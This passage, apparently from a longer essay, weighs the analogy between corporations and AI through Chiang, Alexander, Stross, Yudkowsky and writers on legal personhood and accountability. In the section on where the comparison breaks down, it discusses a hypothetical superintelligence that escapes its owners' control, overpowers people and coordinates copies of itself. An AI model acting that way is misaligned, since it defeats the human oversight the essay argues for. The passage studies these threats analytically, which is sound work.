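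His other lessons concern regulation. He expects it to follow disasters, as it did in finance. The United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929, and new rules followed the crisis of 2008. He also thinks societies spend far too little on training the lawyers, auditors and inspectors who will oversee machines. He could have drawn similar lessons from railways or nuclear power stations, which nobody calls artificial intelligences. Danzig acknowledges the important difference that armies and civil services had centuries to develop their controls, while machines are spreading much faster.

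### Runaway capitalism and slow AI

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) drew a bolder conclusion from the resemblance. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI whose goal is to pick strawberries and which covers the whole planet with strawberry fields. Chiang suggests that technologists find this believable because their own companies pursue growth in the same way. The imaginary AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. Chiang thinks corporations lack it too, because capitalism doesn't reward managers for using theirs. He concludes that fears of superintelligent AI are probably sincere but reflect the habits of Silicon Valley rather than a real threat. He would rather we worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

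The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agreed that companies and future AIs might be alike in some ways. Facebook's employees know that people value time with their friends offline, so in a sense the company knows it too, but it has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander objected to using the resemblance as evidence that AI is harmless. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that doesn't show that nobody will ever build one. Likewise, the appalling behaviour of some people in Hollywood doesn't show that global warming, which many celebrities there worry about, isn't happening. Alexander added that the worry about AI didn't start in Silicon Valley, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed it before the technology industry took an interest.

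Several readers thought Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was really writing about capitalism. They were right that the case for regulating technology companies doesn't require AI to be safe, since both could be dangerous. But Chiang also denies that fears about AI reflect a real threat, and the resemblance between companies and AI doesn't support that denial and, if anything, counts against it. Chiang thinks a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet with strawberries is in nobody's interest. Yet on Chiang's own account, companies are run by people capable of seeing the harm they do, and the companies carry on regardless. So we can't rely on insight to change what an AI does either.

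Some of Chiang's arguments are about AI itself and don't depend on comparing it to corporations. One is that the term "superintelligence" is so vague that it could as easily mean a benevolent genie as a destroyer. A reader of Alexander's replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, we have no reason to assume that most of them would be safe to live with. Chiang also argues that the AI of 2017 could master Go but was a long way from cooking scrambled eggs in a stranger's kitchen.

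According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang later said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. His claim fits the fear that employers will use AI to cut wages, but it fits less well with the fear that an AI will escape its owners' control.

Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, used the comparison to make predictions. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2017) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain created a register of companies. Whatever its official purpose, a corporation must bring in revenue or it will go bust or be taken over by a bigger rival. It can do this by serving its customers, but also by lobbying or bribing officials for more favourable laws.

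Regulators are supposed to prevent this, but Stross describes two ways they fail. Governments often recruit them from the industry, because few other people understand it, and they may then favour their former colleagues, a problem known as regulatory capture. Regulators can also be too slow. The European Union's requirement for websites to warn visitors about cookies, small files that can track them, took effect in 2011, but by then many sites had found other ways to track people. Stross expected the law to have even more trouble with software that changes faster than any corporation.

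These are sensible warnings, but calling corporations AI adds little to them. The companies that build AI are ordinary corporations and can capture their regulators as other corporations can. The warning about speed relies on a difference between corporations and software, as the word "slow" implies. Stross points out another difference, which is that the AI in the standard thought experiment has the single goal of making as many paperclips as possible, while a real corporation also pursues profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge.

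### Where the comparison breaks down

Yudkowsky's discussion on Arbital accepts that some corporations, such as tobacco companies, have treated outsiders psychopathically. But he thinks several things restrain a corporation that would not restrain a superintelligent paperclip-maker:

- Its members are human. Tobacco executives may tolerate their customers' deaths, but they would object to a plan that turned them into paperclips too.
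- The law can punish its managers personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company might profit, but the people who arranged it would risk prison for a small share of the gain.
- It has to deal with equals. Other companies, governments and the public consist of people who think as fast as its own staff and are often as clever. A superintelligence might not need to bargain with people it could simply overpower.
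- It thinks at human speed. If an AI thought a thousand times as fast as a person, a two-month lead over its nearest rival would be worth about 167 years of human thought.
- It grows by hiring people, who have to explain things to one another in words. An AI could add computing power to a single mind, or run copies of itself that cooperated perfectly.

Most of these points are about a hypothetical machine, and some are better supported than others. Software can clearly work faster than people. But copies don't cooperate perfectly just because they are copies, as the poor coordination among Shen and colleagues' agents shows. A superintelligence might coordinate much better, but that would require a further advance.

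Yudkowsky names several mistakes people make when they ignore differences like these. The examples here are invented, except where they repeat a slogan he criticises.

- **Continuum fallacy:** treating two things as alike because no sharp line separates them. "Intelligence comes in degrees and a carmaker has some, so a superintelligence would be nothing new."
- **Noncentral fallacy:** putting something in a category on a technicality, then treating it as a typical member. "Boeing designs better aircraft than any one engineer could, so it is a superintelligence, so we know what living with superintelligence is like."
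- **Reference class tennis:** trading comparisons, each chosen for the answer it gives. One person says that AI is like a corporation, and we control corporations. Another says that it is like an invasive species, and those get out of control.
- **"Precedented therefore harmless":** assuming that something is safe because we have survived something similar. "Superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations."
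- **Derailing:** changing the subject to another danger. "Corporations are the real danger", with no argument that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely.

Chiang comes close to derailing the discussion when he dismisses worries about Google's AI laboratory and says the real worry is Google, though he does at least argue, in his remark about scrambled eggs, that dangerous AI was far off. Danzig says his approach "normalizes" machine intelligence. That could encourage readers to think machine intelligence is harmless because it has a precedent, but he doesn't draw that conclusion.

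Yudkowsky's criticism applies only if the differences matter to the question being asked. They matter a great deal to whether people could stop a superintelligence, but much less to whether an inspector will go easy on a former employer.

### Legal persons and responsibility

Chalmers points out that a verbal question can have serious consequences in law. Suppose a statute required a person to review every decision by an "AI system", and defined the term as any man-made system that decides by rules. The statute would then cover a benefits office staffed entirely by people, and require human review of decisions that people had already made. Limiting the definition to machines would avoid this problem, even if philosophers disagreed with the restriction.

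In debates about responsibility, however, the important word is usually "person". Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths* that a legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Corporations qualify, but so do some temples in India and a river in New Zealand, so legal personhood is no evidence that a corporation is intelligent. Legal personhood may be granted because it is useful, such as for letting a company own property and sign contracts, or because the thing receiving it is thought to matter for its own sake.

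Different legal theories treat a corporate person as shorthand for a set of agreements among people, a creation of the state, or a real entity with interests of its own. Only the last theory resembles the claim that organisations are agents, and Chesterman notes that theorists and sociologists like it more than judges and legislators do.

Some people argue that if the law can treat companies as persons to make trade easier, it could treat AI systems as persons to make someone answerable for the harm they cause. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they do. Chesterman thinks the analogy with corporations fails, because a corporation's decisions trace back to people, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer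 could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. Chesterman would instead impose strict duties of oversight on people and require financial security against possible harm. AI can do business without personhood, since the law already treats a contract made by software as the act of its user.

Even if ialdabaoth's comparison of officials to neurons worked for intelligence, it would not work for responsibility, because we can ask officials, unlike neurons, to explain their decisions, and dismiss them if the explanations are bad.

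Still, tracing a corporate decision to someone accountable can be harder than Chesterman suggests. The carmaker in the battery example launched a product that both departments opposed. A court can fine the company, which has some effect because shareholders and managers lose money. An AI with no such people behind it could perhaps pay compensation from a fund, but nobody would have a reason to be more careful next time.

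Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility gets lost. They attribute ethics sinks in bureaucracies to the way people design the technology and the institution, and deny that AI inevitably creates them. In their account, Weber's hierarchy is a system for assigning responsibility. Officials give up much of their discretion and in return take little blame for following the rules, while responsibility passes up the hierarchy to elected politicians. Schmitz and Bryson would introduce AI only if people remain clearly accountable, staff can check that the system works, and the system damages neither the bureaucracy's legitimacy nor its ability to provide long-term stability.

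Suppose the benefits office replaces its doctor with a model that scores each applicant's ability to work, and a clerk must sign every decision but cannot question the score. The clerk is nominally responsible for a medical judgement that nobody in the office has made. The office could avoid this ethics sink by keeping a doctor who is responsible for the scores and has enough time to examine doubtful cases and the authority to overrule the model.
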